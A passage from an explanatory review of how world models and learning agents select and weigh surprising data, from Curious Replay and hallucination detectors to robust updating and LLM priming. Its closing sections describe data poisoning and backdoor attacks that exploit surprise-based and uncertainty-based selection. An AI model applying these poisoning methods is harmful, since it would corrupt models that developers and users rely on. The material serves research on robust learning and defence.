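Here the loss is the model's error the last time it trained on the record, and v is the number of times it had trained on the record before that. The first term gives higher priority to records the model has hardly used, whether or not they were surprising. With the team's settings of c = 10,000 and β = 0.7, this term shrinks by 30% with each replay. The second term gives higher priority to records the model predicts badly. The constant ε, set to 0.01, keeps this term above zero, and α, set to 0.7, reduces differences between records, so ten times the loss makes the term only about five times as large. New records start with a priority of 100,000, so the model is likely to train on them soon.

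For some illustrative losses, the priorities are:

| Record | Count term | Loss term | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not replayed yet | – | – | 100,000 |
| Replayed once, loss 100 | 10,000 | 25 | 10,025 |
| Replayed 10 times, loss 100 | 404 | 25 | 429 |
| Replayed 30 times, loss 100 | under 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Replayed 30 times, loss 1,000 | under 1 | 126 | 126 |

For the first dozen or so replays, the ranking mostly reflects how fresh a record is. Surprise matters only after that.

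In a test of Curious Replay, a simulated agent explored an empty arena, and a magenta ball appeared after 500,000 steps. The agent's only reward came from Plan2Explore, which rewards disagreement between models. With uniform replay, the agent saw the ball for tens of thousands of steps and its world model still couldn't represent it properly. With Curious Replay, it touched the ball for the fifth time within 50,000 steps of its appearance, more than six times sooner than with uniform replay. It didn't touch the ball more often overall, because the other agents had caught up by step 900,000. Uniform replay did just as well when the ball was there from the start, so the benefit came from adapting faster to a change.

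Kauvar and colleagues also used Crafter, a survival game in which each discovery makes others possible. The player needs wood to make a pickaxe, and the pickaxe to collect stone. DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model from images and practises using its predictions, scored 14.5% with uniform replay and 19.4% with Curious Replay, the best published score in 2023. Humans score about 50%. More training alone did not improve the older DreamerV2. When the team trained it eight times as often, its score with uniform replay went from 11.7% to 11.0%, while with Curious Replay it reached 15.7%.

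Surprise accounts for only part of these gains. On Crafter, the agent scored 17.3% with only the loss term and 16.2% with only the count term, which ignores surprise. In the arena, compared with using both terms, the agent took 3.6 times as long to reach the ball with only the loss term and 4.4 times as long with only the count term. On 20 standard control tasks in which nothing changes, Curious Replay made almost no difference to DreamerV3 (an average of 735 against 740) and lowered DreamerV2's average from 716 to 644.

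### Noise that is already in the buffer

Kauvar and colleagues argue that noise should be less of a problem when loss sets replay priority than when curiosity drives exploration. A curious agent can stay in front of a random screen and keep producing new noise, whereas in replay the model only has to fit past outcomes stored in the buffer.

Replaying footage of static won't keep the robot in the hall, but a stored outcome can still be impossible to predict from what came before it. A large enough network could memorise the outcome, but a smaller one would keep failing to predict it, so the record would keep its high priority. Suppose 1% of the robot's records come from a loose wire, and their loss stays 100 times as high as that of the rest. Once the count terms have faded, the formula will devote about a fifth of the robot's training to those records. Active learners that select from fixed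 datasets similarly waste labels on noisy examples.

The team ran one test with noise, in which a simulated walker had to learn to walk while the background changed to a random image at every step. Curious Replay did as well as uniform replay. However, every record in that test had a random background, so the noise raised all the priorities together. A test with only some noisy records would be harder, because the method could then replay those records more often.

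### Where a large world model goes wrong

Replay can only reuse experience the agent already has. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) studied which new experience a model needs. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and arcade games. They then trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for testing.

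They use "hallucination" to mean a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what the simulator does. The first kind occurs when the model compresses the current image, before it predicts anything. For example, if a maze has an unfamiliar layout, the model could place the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. In the second kind, the model ignores the agent's action and shows a typical future instead. In the third, it predicts something physically impossible, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

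Hansen and Wang propose three warning signs that require no labels or extra training:

- **Round-trip error.** The model turns its compressed prediction into an image and compresses that image again. If the two compressed versions differ a lot, the prediction is suspect.
- **Instability.** The model forms each prediction by removing noise in several steps. If the prediction is still shifting in the later steps, the model has little to go on.
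- **Disagreement between random starts.** The model makes the same prediction several times from different random noise, and the measure is how much the results vary.

They divide each measure by the amount of motion in the scene. On 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, all three measures had a correlation of about −0.80 with prediction quality, so predictions tended to be worse when the measures were higher.

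That figure probably overstates how well the measures detect ignorance. Prediction quality here means improvement over repeating the last frame, which is hard to beat in a scene where little moves. Dividing by motion also makes the warnings larger in such scenes. The team tested how well each signal picked out the sequences in which the model did worse than repeating the last frame, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three measures scored 0.92 to 0.94, but motion alone scored 0.93. The measures had a clearer advantage at detecting ignored actions, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 against 0.80 for motion alone.

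Disagreement between random starts can also come from randomness in the environment. A perfect model of a fair coin should predict heads from some starts and tails from others, yet Hansen and Wang treat disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

They argue that hallucination depends mainly on coverage, meaning how much of the range of situations and actions the data include. Maps of four tasks show errors concentrated where the agent had rarely been. In the training data, the 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of the frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. When the team gave every task an equal share of further training, predictions on held-out data improved by 0.88 decibels more than the original model's, without new data or any measure of surprise. But distance from the nearest training data scored only 0.73 at identifying sequences where the model's predictions were worse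 than a frozen image, so sparse data don't explain all the errors.

### Fifty new attempts at an unfamiliar task

Hansen and Wang then used the round-trip error to collect data. The agent simulated many sequences of actions, chose the one with the highest predicted error, carried out its first 16 steps and planned again. To compare this with other ways of collecting data, they gathered 50 attempts per task with each method, on the ten unseen tasks and ten familiar ones, and retrained the model on each resulting dataset.

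The table gives results on the unseen tasks. The middle column shows each model's improvement over repeating the last frame, tested on equal amounts of expert behaviour and human play. The last column shows the score, from 0 to 1, of an agent that used that model to plan its actions. An agent acting at random scored 0.118.

| New training data | Prediction, compared with a frozen image | Planning score |
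|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| High predicted error | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

Seeking predicted error clearly beat acting at random, but it was not the best source of data for planning. Each score comes from only 30 episodes, so the gap between 0.325 and 0.362 could be chance. The curious agent also didn't need an expert or a person at a keyboard, which matters for a robot whose owner has little time to operate it. The combined set scored highest, but it appears to have pooled the other sets, which would give it several times as much data.

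The results with random data show why a world model shouldn't be judged by its predictions alone. Adding these data improved image prediction by about 15 decibels, yet the agent planned worse than with no new data. One possible reason is that an agent acting at random rarely gets near the goal, so the model sees little of the situations that decide whether a plan works. Hansen and Wang similarly argue that tasks involve a much narrower range of situations than an agent could get into, and that planning scores mostly reflect accuracy within that range. They leave open whether their results carry over to real robots with noisy sensors.

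### Data that are novel and still learnable

High predicted error doesn't guarantee that the model can learn from the data. In *OnlineWM*, Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore look for training data that are both novel, meaning the current model predicts them badly, and learnable, meaning training can improve those predictions. They take this criterion from a 2024 paper on open-ended AI by Hughes and colleagues. Learning-progress bonuses are also meant to favor such data.

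Miao and colleagues, however, measure learnability only indirectly. They run 32 copies of Minecraft at once. In each, they try eight random actions from the same starting point and record the model's loss on every outcome. The average of the eight losses measures how hard the scene is, and the difference between each loss and that average measures how hard the action is. The method then pairs hard scenes with easy actions and easy scenes with hard actions.

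Suppose three actions have losses of 8, 10 and 12 in a dense forest, and losses of 2, 3 and 4 in an open field. The method would choose the action with a loss of 8 in the forest and the one with a loss of 4 in the field. A rule that always took the hardest action would choose the ones with losses of 12 and 4. The team tried that rule and found it made training unstable.

This is a rough stand-in for learnability. If one of the 32 worlds contained nothing but noise, all its actions would have high losses, and the method would still collect data from it. The replay buffer provides some protection, because the score that keeps a record in the buffer falls to 1% of its original value after six uses. A noisy record therefore can't keep being replayed indefinitely, whereas it could under the Curious Replay formula.

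The team started from a model with 8 billion parameters and tested how well its predicted video followed the player's commands:

| Training | Commands followed, strict measure | Error in camera rotation |
|---|---|---|
| None in Minecraft | 24.0% | 0.691 |
| Random selection | 35.6% | 0.639 |
| Balanced selection | 39.3% | 0.503 |
| Balanced selection and contrasting outcomes | 42.5% | 0.407 |

In the last row, the model also learned to distinguish the outcome of the chosen action from the most similar outcome of another action. For following commands, having any Minecraft data mattered most, since random selection added 11.6 percentage points and choosing the data well added another 3.7. For camera rotation, better selection mattered more.

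The method depends on a simulator that can return to the same moment so the agent can try something else. Miao and colleagues know all eight outcomes before they choose, so their rule is closer to selecting records than to exploring. After the household robot hits a glass door, it can't return to the moment before and see what would have happened if it had turned left.

### Varied behaviour instead of uncertainty

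*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) collects data on a real robot without seeking uncertainty. A robot arm plays with objects for up to eight hours without supervision. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, uses an image of the table to suggest a task, such as stacking one block on another. A second model turns the instruction into movements. The team deliberately varies the wording because an unfamiliar verb or description often makes the arm behave differently. The arm misses and drops objects without detecting its mistakes, but the camera records them all.

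They prefer this to exploration driven by novelty or uncertainty because it needs no specially designed reward or extra networks. It also varies what the robot is trying to do instead of adding random movements, so the data should look more like the behaviour of the robots whose performance the model will later predict.

The tests used more than 500 clips from over 20 robot policies (the programs that choose a robot's actions). The researchers trained models on six hours each of human demonstrations, human play and robot play, and measured how different the predicted images looked from the real ones. For successful attempts, the three scores were almost the same (0.084, 0.086 and 0.082, where lower is better). For missed grasps, they were 0.080, 0.071 and 0.066. Models trained on successful demonstrations often predicted success when the robot failed.

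After training on 30 hours of robot play, the model predicted success rates for 18 policies that correlated at 0.88 with the rates in real trials. The model trained on human play did worst in this test. The researchers suggest that varied data can even do harm if it doesn't match how the policies behave.

The order of training may matter too. In one version, Yin and colleagues began with play that resembled successful demonstrations and gradually added less familiar play. This slightly improved predictions in five of six categories, including slips and collisions, but slightly worsened them for missed grasps. These small gains fit the idea that a model learns more from unusual events once it can predict ordinary ones.

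The experiments didn't include an uncertainty-seeking robot, so they don't show that play is better than seeking uncertainty. The researchers acknowledge that their method collects many redundant attempts, and they suggest prioritizing uncertain or under-represented interactions in future.

### Actions whose consequences are missing

*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison, though only in simulation. It starts from the problem of models that ignore actions. Suppose left and right at a junction lead to different rooms, and an expert turns left 99% of the time. A model that always predicts the left-hand room will be right 99% of the time while ignoring the action.

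They measure how much a model can learn from such data by the mutual information between the action and the next state, given the current state. This is 0.08 bits at this junction, and would be 1 bit if the robot turned each way half the time. They prove that this quantity limits how much knowing the action can improve any model's predictions when the situations and behaviour are the same as in the data. Different data can raise the limit, but more training or a larger network can't.

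Their method, AIM, rewards the robot for collecting those data:

reward = [log q(action | state, next state) − log β(action | state)] + [log ρ(state) − log d(state)]

In the first bracket, β is the probability of the action in the data so far, and q is its probability once the result is known. The bracket equals the action's surprisal before seeing the result minus its surprisal afterwards. If the robot has turned right only 1% of the time, and the result leaves no doubt that it turned right, the first bracket is 6.64 bits. If a screen shows random static whatever the robot does, the first bracket is zero. The second bracket favours states that are common in the target situations, ρ, but rare in the existing data, d. The team had no specific target, so it treated all states as equally important. The second bracket could still attract a robot to a random screen, because each new picture would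 count as a rare state.

The first part resembles empowerment, a reward for having control over what happens next. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025), a simple grid-world agent rewarded only for empowerment stayed where it started, which suggests why the second part is needed.

Bateman and colleagues tested AIM on a simulated arm that pushes a T-shaped block. They started with 3,000 expert episodes and added 500 from another source. They then measured how much of the arm's tip and the block the model drew in the right place over 33 steps. One test used a weak policy that imitated the expert, and another used a policy that pushed the block away from its goal.

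| Training data | Arm tip, weak policy | Block, weak policy | Arm tip, pushing away | Block, pushing away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert episodes | 26.7% | 32.2% | 29.7% | 19.0% |
| + 500 seeking prediction error | 22.2% | 39.3% | 26.7% | 24.2% |
| + 500 recovering from mistakes | 27.2% | 37.8% | 31.4% | 21.6% |
| + 500 from AIM | 48.5% | 40.3% | 37.5% | 20.1% |
| 300,000 expert episodes | 27.5% | 40.0% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

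Prediction error was a bad guide when results were measured at the arm's tip, where 500 AIM episodes helped more than 297,000 extra expert ones. When results were measured by the block, prediction error was almost as good as AIM with the weak policy, and somewhat better than AIM when the policy pushed the block away. The paper's claim that AIM was the only method to improve control consistently therefore depends on its choice to measure the arm's tip, which responds most directly to the robot's actions.

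It is also unclear whether action influence explains the gain. When the team removed the first bracket from the reward, leaving only the preference for rare states, the combined score for arm and block with the weak policy stayed at 34.4%. Without the second bracket, it was 34.0%. All versions started from expert behaviour and explored variations on it, which may have mattered more than either bracket. Bateman and colleagues suggest that other exploration methods produce "islands" of experience that the model can't connect to what it has already learned.

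### Surprise, coverage or relevance

These studies can't be ranked against one another, because they measured different things in different situations:

| Study | How it chose data | What it measured | Test situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kauvar and colleagues | Records little used or badly predicted | Time to reach a new object, game score | The environment in which the agent was learning |
| Hansen and Wang | Actions with high predicted error | Image prediction, planning | Ten tasks absent from the original training |
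| Miao and colleagues | Hard scenes with easy actions, and the reverse | Whether video followed commands | Difficult Minecraft scenes |
| Yin and colleagues | Varied instructions to a real robot | Image prediction, predicted success rates | Successes and failures of many robot policies |
| Bateman and colleagues | Rare states, and rare actions with recognisable effects | Position of arm and block | Weak policies and a policy with the opposite aim |

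The best evidence for surprise itself comes from Curious Replay, where the loss term improved results beyond what the count term achieved. Both versions used the same world model and drew all their records from the agent's own buffer. But better replay also changed how the agent behaved, and so which data it collected next.

Coverage explains several results at least as well as surprise does. Equal sampling across tasks improved predictions without any measure of surprise, and AIM did about as well when it rewarded only rare states. In a small grid world, Bateman and colleagues found that random actions were the best source of data when each attempt began in a random place, but did much worse when every attempt began in the same place. The advantage came from the range of starting points, and an agent in a real home can't choose where it starts so freely.

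But broad coverage didn't help much when it covered the wrong things. Human play tied for the best planning score of any single source in Hansen and Wang's experiments, but gave the worst predictions of success rates in Yin and colleagues' robot trials. Results also changed with the test set within a single study. In Hansen and Wang's image prediction tests, the model trained on human play beat the one trained on expert data by about 1 decibel on a mixture of expert behaviour and human play, but lost by 0.4 decibels on expert behaviour alone.

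## How far should one anomaly change the agent's model?

An agent that has chosen good data must still decide how much one strange observation should change its model. Suppose the household robot has crossed the hall hundreds of times, always in about 20 seconds, and today the crossing takes 30. Its clock may have glitched, a cat may have sat in its path, or its owner may have laid a thick carpet that will make every future crossing take about 30 seconds.

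If the clock glitched, the robot should ignore the reading and keep its old estimate. If there is a new carpet, it should trust the one new reading over hundreds of old ones. If a cat got in the way, the reading was accurate, so the robot should keep it, but as one slow crossing among hundreds. It should still expect the next crossing to take 20 seconds, but slightly raise the probability that something will get in the way.

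The surprisal is the same in all three cases, because the reading is the same. The right response depends on how often clocks fail, cats sit down and floors change, and the robot needs some estimate of those rates before it gets the reading.

### One reading, four answers

The robot estimates how many seconds longer the hall takes to cross today than usual. Before it sets off, its belief is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, because dust and a low battery make a small difference from day to day. Its timing errors have a scale of 1 second, and today it measures a delay of 10 seconds.

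If the timing errors are Gaussian too, the belief and the reading are equally precise, so the estimate is 5, halfway between them. This is a bad answer whether the clock glitched or there is a new carpet. It happens because the Gaussian penalty for a miss grows with the square of the miss. One 10-second miss has a penalty of 50 (half of 10²), while two 5-second misses have a total penalty of only 25, so the two smaller misses are more probable under this model.

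A Student-t distribution allows for occasional large errors, which become more common as its degrees of freedom, ν, decrease. With ν = 3, about one error in 470 exceeds ten times the noise scale, whereas Gaussian errors practically never do. If the robot assumes Student-t noise, the most probable value is about 0.40, so the reading barely changes the estimate.

The difference comes from a weight:

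weight = (ν + 1) / (ν + r²/σ²)

Here r is the gap between the reading and the estimate, and σ is the noise scale. With Gaussian noise, a reading pulls the estimate in proportion to r. Student-t noise multiplies that pull by the weight. One way to understand the formula is to suppose that the clock's precision varies over time. The weight is then the precision the robot should expect the clock to have had when it gave the reading, given how far off the reading seems.

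In this example, the estimate is the reading multiplied by weight / (1 + weight). The weight also depends on the estimate, so the robot has to repeat the calculation until both stop changing. Starting from an estimate of 0, it gets a weight of 4/103 and a new estimate of 0.37, then an estimate of 0.40 in the next round.

| Reading | Estimate with Gaussian noise | Weight with Student-t noise | Most probable value with Student-t noise |
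|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

A reading of about 2.9 moves the estimate furthest, to 1.15. The robot learns progressively less from larger, more surprising readings.

The answer reverses if the robot trusts its clock but thinks that halls sometimes change drastically. The Student-t distribution then describes its belief about the hall, the Gaussian describes the clock, and the most probable value is 9.60. If both distributions are Student-t, there are two equally probable peaks, at 0.31 and 9.69, and the robot can't tell from a single reading whether the clock was wrong or the hall changed.

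### When the rules may have changed

A change point is a moment at which the rules of the environment change, so that older data mislead. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, worked out how an ideal learner should respond if changes happen at random with a known probability. They assume that each change replaces the quantity the learner is estimating with a fresh value from the original prior, meaning the beliefs the learner held before it had any data. The learner compares two probabilities of the new reading:

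S = probability under the original prior / probability under current beliefs

It then calculates

update rate = mS / (1 + mS)

where m is the prior odds of a change, or the chance of a change divided by the chance of no change. The new belief is a mixture of two beliefs. One adds the reading to everything the learner already knew. The other starts again from the original prior and learns from this reading alone. The update rate is the weight on starting again, and it equals the probability that a change has just happened.

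With a 1% chance of change, m is 1/99. If S is 1, the rate is 0.01, the same as the chance of a change before the reading arrived. If S is 10, the rate is about 0.09, so the learner mostly keeps its old data. The rate reaches 0.5 when S is 99 and about 0.91 when S is 1,000.

A high surprisal doesn't by itself produce a high S. Every image on the random screen has a surprisal of 10 bits under the learner's current prediction, but it is just as improbable under the original prior, so S stays at 1. Liakoni and colleagues show that the update rate depends on how far an observation's surprisal under the current prediction exceeds its surprisal under the original prior. S doubles with each additional bit of that difference.

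This model doesn't allow for a faulty clock. The robot's current beliefs make a 30-second crossing almost impossible, so S is enormous and the robot starts again after one reading. Liakoni and colleagues also consider environments in which an improbable reading is a passing outlier. The formula for the rate stays the same, but the rate becomes the weight on ignoring the reading. The same rate can therefore lead a learner to discard either what it learned before or the new reading, depending on which kind of environment its designer assumed.

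A learner may also have no idea how often changes happen. *Balancing New Against Old Information* proposes a rule for this case, called surprise-minimisation learning. It measures surprise as the KL divergence between the learner's current beliefs and the beliefs that somebody with no previous opinion would form from the new reading alone. The learner then moves its beliefs towards that newcomer's beliefs, and it moves further when the surprise is larger. In the Gaussian case, the new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the reading, with

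weight on the reading = √[mS / (1 + mS)], where S = r² / (2σ²)

Here S is the new measure of surprise, and m only sets how readily the learner revises its estimate. If m is 0.1, a reading of 1 gets a weight of 0.22, while the reading of 10 gets a weight of 0.91, which gives an estimate of 9.1. This weight rises with the gap, whereas the Student-t weight falls.

The paper tested this rule on readings scattered around a mean that jumped without warning, on average once in 15 readings. The rule had a lower error than any fixed weight, including the best one for that frequency of jumps. Its error was close to that of a Bayesian method that needs to know or estimate the frequency, but was clearly higher when jumps came only once in 100 readings. When Liakoni and colleagues tested the rule, it did well just after a change but badly later, because it puts a fixed limit on how certain the learner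 can become. A robot using it would adapt to the new carpet quickly and then keep reacting to ordinary timing errors.

### What a second reading adds

Suppose each crossing has a 1% chance of a clock glitch and a 1% chance of a lasting change to the hall. Either one is equally likely to shift the measured time by any amount from 10 seconds faster to 30 seconds slower. The hall is otherwise constant, and ordinary timing errors have a scale of 1 second. After the first reading of 10, the glitch and the change are each 50% likely.

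The robot crosses again and is 10.3 seconds slower than usual. If the hall has changed, the robot should expect about this delay. If the first reading was a glitch, the second requires another glitch or a change that happens to give almost the same number. The odds are now about 540 to 1 for an earlier change. If the second reading had been 0.2 seconds instead, the odds would have been about 770 to 1 for a glitch.

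One more crossing therefore settles what analyzing the first reading could not, provided the robot did not throw out its old records after that reading. Liakoni and colleagues describe a learner that holds several hypotheses about when the last change happened, each with an estimate based only on the data since then. Each new reading raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it best.

The exact method adds a hypothesis with every reading, so it needs a growing amount of memory. The team's approximations keep a fixed number of hypotheses. In simulations covering 30 combinations of noise and frequency of change, the quantity to be estimated had a variance of 1, and a version with 20 sampled histories had a mean squared error at most 0.033 above the exact method's.

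These methods still depend on a reasonable guess about how often changes happen. In one low-noise test, every method tuned for one change every 250 readings did much worse when changes were more frequent. The model also treats each change as producing conditions the robot hasn't seen before. If the owner sends the carpet away for cleaning, the robot will learn the bare floor from scratch, even though it already has hundreds of records of that floor.

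A second reading separates lasting causes from passing ones, but it doesn't show whether either reading was true. A clock that has started to run 50% fast will show 30 seconds every time. A cat that has wandered off produces the same two readings as a glitch, and a person who faked the first reading may be able to fake the second. The robot needs another source of information, such as a camera, to resolve these cases.

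### Ignoring the sensor that surprises

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) present WISER, a method that uses surprise to decide which sensors an agent should ignore. It works with DreamerV3, the agent from the Curious Replay tests. At every step, DreamerV3 makes two probabilistic estimates of the current state of its surroundings, one from its history alone and one that also uses the new sensor readings. Surprise is the KL divergence between the two estimates. In simulated driving and navigation, surprise rose as the team added more noise to the sensor data.

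This is a form of Bayesian surprise, which was zero for the random screen. The results probably differ because the robot's model already included the screen's randomness. DreamerV3 had trained on clean images, so its model didn't include the possibility of a broken camera and would tend to treat static as a sudden change in its surroundings.

WISER first calculates the surprise that each sensor causes on its own. It then masks the sensors one after another, starting with the most surprising, and recalculates the surprise each time. The agent acts on the set of readings that gives the least surprise. With seven sensors, this takes 14 calculations, compared with 128 for every combination. WISER also masks random sensors during training so that a missing one doesn't cause surprise by itself.

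In the driving tests, the researchers corrupted up to five sensors with random noise, glare, jitter or delay. The ordinary agent's score often fell to near zero or below, while the agent with WISER usually lost much less. Delay hurt every agent. One likely reason is that a slightly old image still looks plausible, so it causes little surprise. At least one sensor still worked in every test, and the method needs a working sensor to fall back on.

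A second version is for an agent with one camera. If the model's reconstruction of an image is more than five standard deviations worse than usual, the agent tries to remove the noise. If that fails, it rejects the image and acts on its own prediction of what it should be seeing. Those predictions drift from reality, so the agent resets its internal state when it accepts an image again. In a test on Cosmos, a model that generates video, the same idea raised the average quality score from 0.755 to 0.810 on a clip of a robot pouring a drink with 75% of the input corrupted.

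Surprise was not always the best detector. Zollicoffer and colleagues compared a filter based on Bayesian surprise with a classifier trained to recognise one kind of random noise. When that noise corrupted three-quarters of the images, the agent scored 572 with the classifier and 242 with the surprise filter. The agent also did better with the classifier when something blocked part of the view, scoring 484 compared with 276. With glare, however, it scored −578 with the classifier and 100 with the surprise filter. The scores varied a lot between runs, but they suggest using a trained detector for faults the designer can anticipate and surprise for many of the others.

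### The same signal, used in opposite ways

WISER discards inputs that the model predicted badly, whereas Curious Replay trains more on them, and Hansen and Wang's agent went looking for them. These uses are compatible because WISER decides what the agent should act on in the next fraction of a second, without changing the model. A car that may need to brake can't wait for a second reading, but a record can stay in the replay buffer for hours while the agent finds out whether anything confirms it.

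Rejecting a surprising input makes sense when the sensor is faulty and the model still fits the environment. Independent sensors that agree with the model's prediction are good evidence of this. Training on the input makes sense when other sensors confirm it or it recurs, and when training on some of these inputs improves the model's predictions of others.

Agreement between a sensor and the model can mislead, as with the glass door. The camera image looks like an open doorway, the model predicts a clear path, and only the bumper detects the collision. A rule that picks the least surprising set of readings could discard the bumper's reading, the only correct one, and leave the robot pushing against the glass. The camera's agreement with the prediction is weak evidence here because the model had interpreted the glass as an open doorway. WISER has an option to require certain sensors, and a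 bumper would be an obvious choice.

Lasting changes are also a problem for the one-camera version. If the owner fits coloured lamps throughout the flat, every image might exceed the threshold, and the robot could steer by its own predictions indefinitely. An apparent fault that persists and affects every room in the same way is more likely to be a real change in the flat, so the robot should eventually train on the images it has been rejecting.

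The WISER team briefly tested changes of this kind in the survival game Crafter, though it considers these tests outside the main scope of its work. It made some enemies invisible, made others look like harmless cows, and turned the grass yellow. Ignoring surprising inputs seemed to help, but the best way to do so depended on the change. Masking inputs one by one worked better for the yellow grass, which mainly affected the colour image, while relying on a single input worked better for the altered enemies, which affected several inputs at once.

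### What one surprising text does to a language model

A neural network that trains on an anomaly has no separate step for deciding what kind of anomaly it is. Training changes parameters the network also uses for other predictions, so the effects can spread. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) measured this spread in language models.

Researchers used one language model to write 1,320 short texts for training another. Each text ended in or near one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "electrician". The 110 texts for each keyword ranged from true facts through invented stories to randomly scrambled words. In each experiment, the researchers put one text into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches, replacing one of the eight ordinary examples in each. They then tested the trained model on prompts that shared the text's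 theme but were otherwise unrelated to it.

After training on a text that claimed people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion, a model also gave vermilion as a possible colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. Sun and colleagues call this priming, and they measure it by how many times more probable the keyword, here "vermilion", becomes as a completion of unrelated prompts. Priming was much weaker when the prompts had a different theme, such as countries or jobs.

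Of eight measurements taken before training, the probability the model gave to the keyword in its text best predicted priming. Training caused priming when that probability was below about one in a thousand (10 bits of surprisal), but very little when it was higher. The pattern appeared separately for each keyword, so it wasn't only because some words are rarer than others. It held in three model families, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, and appeared after training on a text only three times, 20 batches apart.

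The gradient doesn't obviously explain the threshold, because the gradient is already at 90% of its maximum size for a word with a probability of 0.1. Another possibility is that a model has to change more in total to memorise a more surprising text. In PaLM 2, priming increased with memorisation over the first five training steps, but in Gemma and Llama the two were not linked this way. Sun and colleagues say the mechanism is still unknown.

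They found two ways to reduce the spread. The first is to rewrite the text so that it leads up to the surprising word. In one example, a claim that ripe bananas are vermilion became a claim that they are a bright red-orange, "more accurately described as vermilion", which made the keyword much less surprising. For the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, such rewriting reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text.

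The second remedy is to cancel the largest 8% of the changes that training made to the parameters and keep the rest. In PaLM 2, this cut priming by a median of 96%, while the model remembered the text almost as well and predicted ordinary Wikipedia text no worse. Cancelling only 4% had a mild effect. The team discovered this by accident; they had expected the largest changes to be the ones worth keeping. They got similar results with Gemma and Llama, but those models were small (2 billion and 7 billion parameters).

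A model should generalise to some extent from one anomaly. A robot that hits a glass door, for example, should become more careful at other doorways too. But Sun and colleagues' models applied a claim about joy to sand and water, which have nothing in common with joy except that a colour can describe them. Neither remedy checks whether a claim is true, so a model could still memorise a false one.

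Sun and colleagues also tried putting each text in the prompt instead of training on it. The link between surprise and priming was then much weaker, though still visible for some keywords. This is a reason to keep a doubtful report in a language-model agent's prompt, and not train on it, until something confirms it.

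## How can surprising inputs be used against a learning agent?

The cat and the faulty clock affected the household robot by accident, but a person can study how the robot learns and mislead it deliberately. Data poisoning means placing or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. An attacker who knows or guesses that a learner favours surprising data knows what kind of data to supply.

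### What a selection rule gives away

Suppose the robot has 50,000 records and time to train on 5,000. Somebody with access to its log alters 250 of them, or 0.5%. If the robot picks its training records at random, about 25 altered ones will be among them, which is again 0.5%. If it picks the 5,000 most surprising records, and the altered ones all look surprising enough, then all 250 get in and make up 5%. In general,

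largest possible share of the training data = altered share of the pool / share of the pool selected

up to a limit of 100%. A robot that trained only on its 500 most surprising records could therefore end up with a training set that was half fake.

Attackers also differ in their aims and knowledge. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) distinguishes attacks that make a classifier less accurate in general from backdoor attacks. A backdoor makes the classifier give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain pattern, while its other answers stay the same. An attacker may have full knowledge of the model (a white-box attack) or only be able to send it inputs and see the answers (a black-box attack).

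### Inputs placed where a classifier is least certain

In *Adversarial Learning*, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) tested an attack on uncertainty sampling, in which a learner requests labels for the examples it is least sure of. Their first test used two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. The learner started with five labelled points from each cloud and drew a straight boundary between the classes. It then repeatedly requested the label of the point nearest the boundary and redrew the boundary.

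Each time the learner was about to choose a point to have labeled, the attacker first added one exactly on the current decision boundary, picking the point that should help the learner least. The learner always chose that point, so the attacker controlled which points were labeled. The labels were correct. An attack published in 2014 apparently relied on wrong labels. It also assumed that the attacker knew the true distribution of the data.

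The attack reduced accuracy for about the first 15 labels but did no lasting damage. Once the boundary was nearly right, more points on it may even have helped the learner refine it.

The delay was much longer when the learner had to tell handwritten fives from sixes, with 784 pixel values per example instead of two coordinates. Some of the attacker's images looked like a five and a six on top of each other. A second classifier supplied the labels and had to call each image a five or a six. A person could have refused to label such an image, as Miller and colleagues point out, so this test may overstate the danger.

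One proposed remedy was to mix selection rules. The learner used another rule with probability p, picking an example either at random or because it was expected to improve predictions most, and used uncertainty sampling the rest of the time. If p is 0.75 and the other rule avoids the attacker's inputs, those inputs take up about a quarter of the labels instead of all of them. The learner did better under attack as p rose from 0.25 to 0.75, and p made little difference when there was no attack.

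Dropping uncertainty sampling was less successful. The expected-improvement rule withstood the attack but chose too many examples from one class and produced a worse boundary. Random choice also withstood the attack but did poorly on the digits without one. The attacker in these tests always targeted uncertainty sampling and picked the inputs that the expected-improvement rule would rank lowest. An attacker who knew about the mixture might have done more damage.

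### Altered images that look uncertain

In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used uncertainty sampling to plant backdoors in image classifiers that already worked well. They gave each classifier a pool of new images, corrupted so that it misclassified them. Over ten rounds, uncertainty sampling selected a tenth of the pool for labeling, and the classifier was trained on those images.

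The attacker could alter 0.5% or 1% of the pool beforehand. The altered images all belonged to one class and kept their correct labels. They carried a faint pattern, and the classifier was less certain about them than it had been before the change. The researchers intended the pattern to be invisible to human labellers, but the experiments took labels from the datasets instead of from people. The attack succeeded on a test image if the classifier assigned the image to the attacker's class once the pattern was added.

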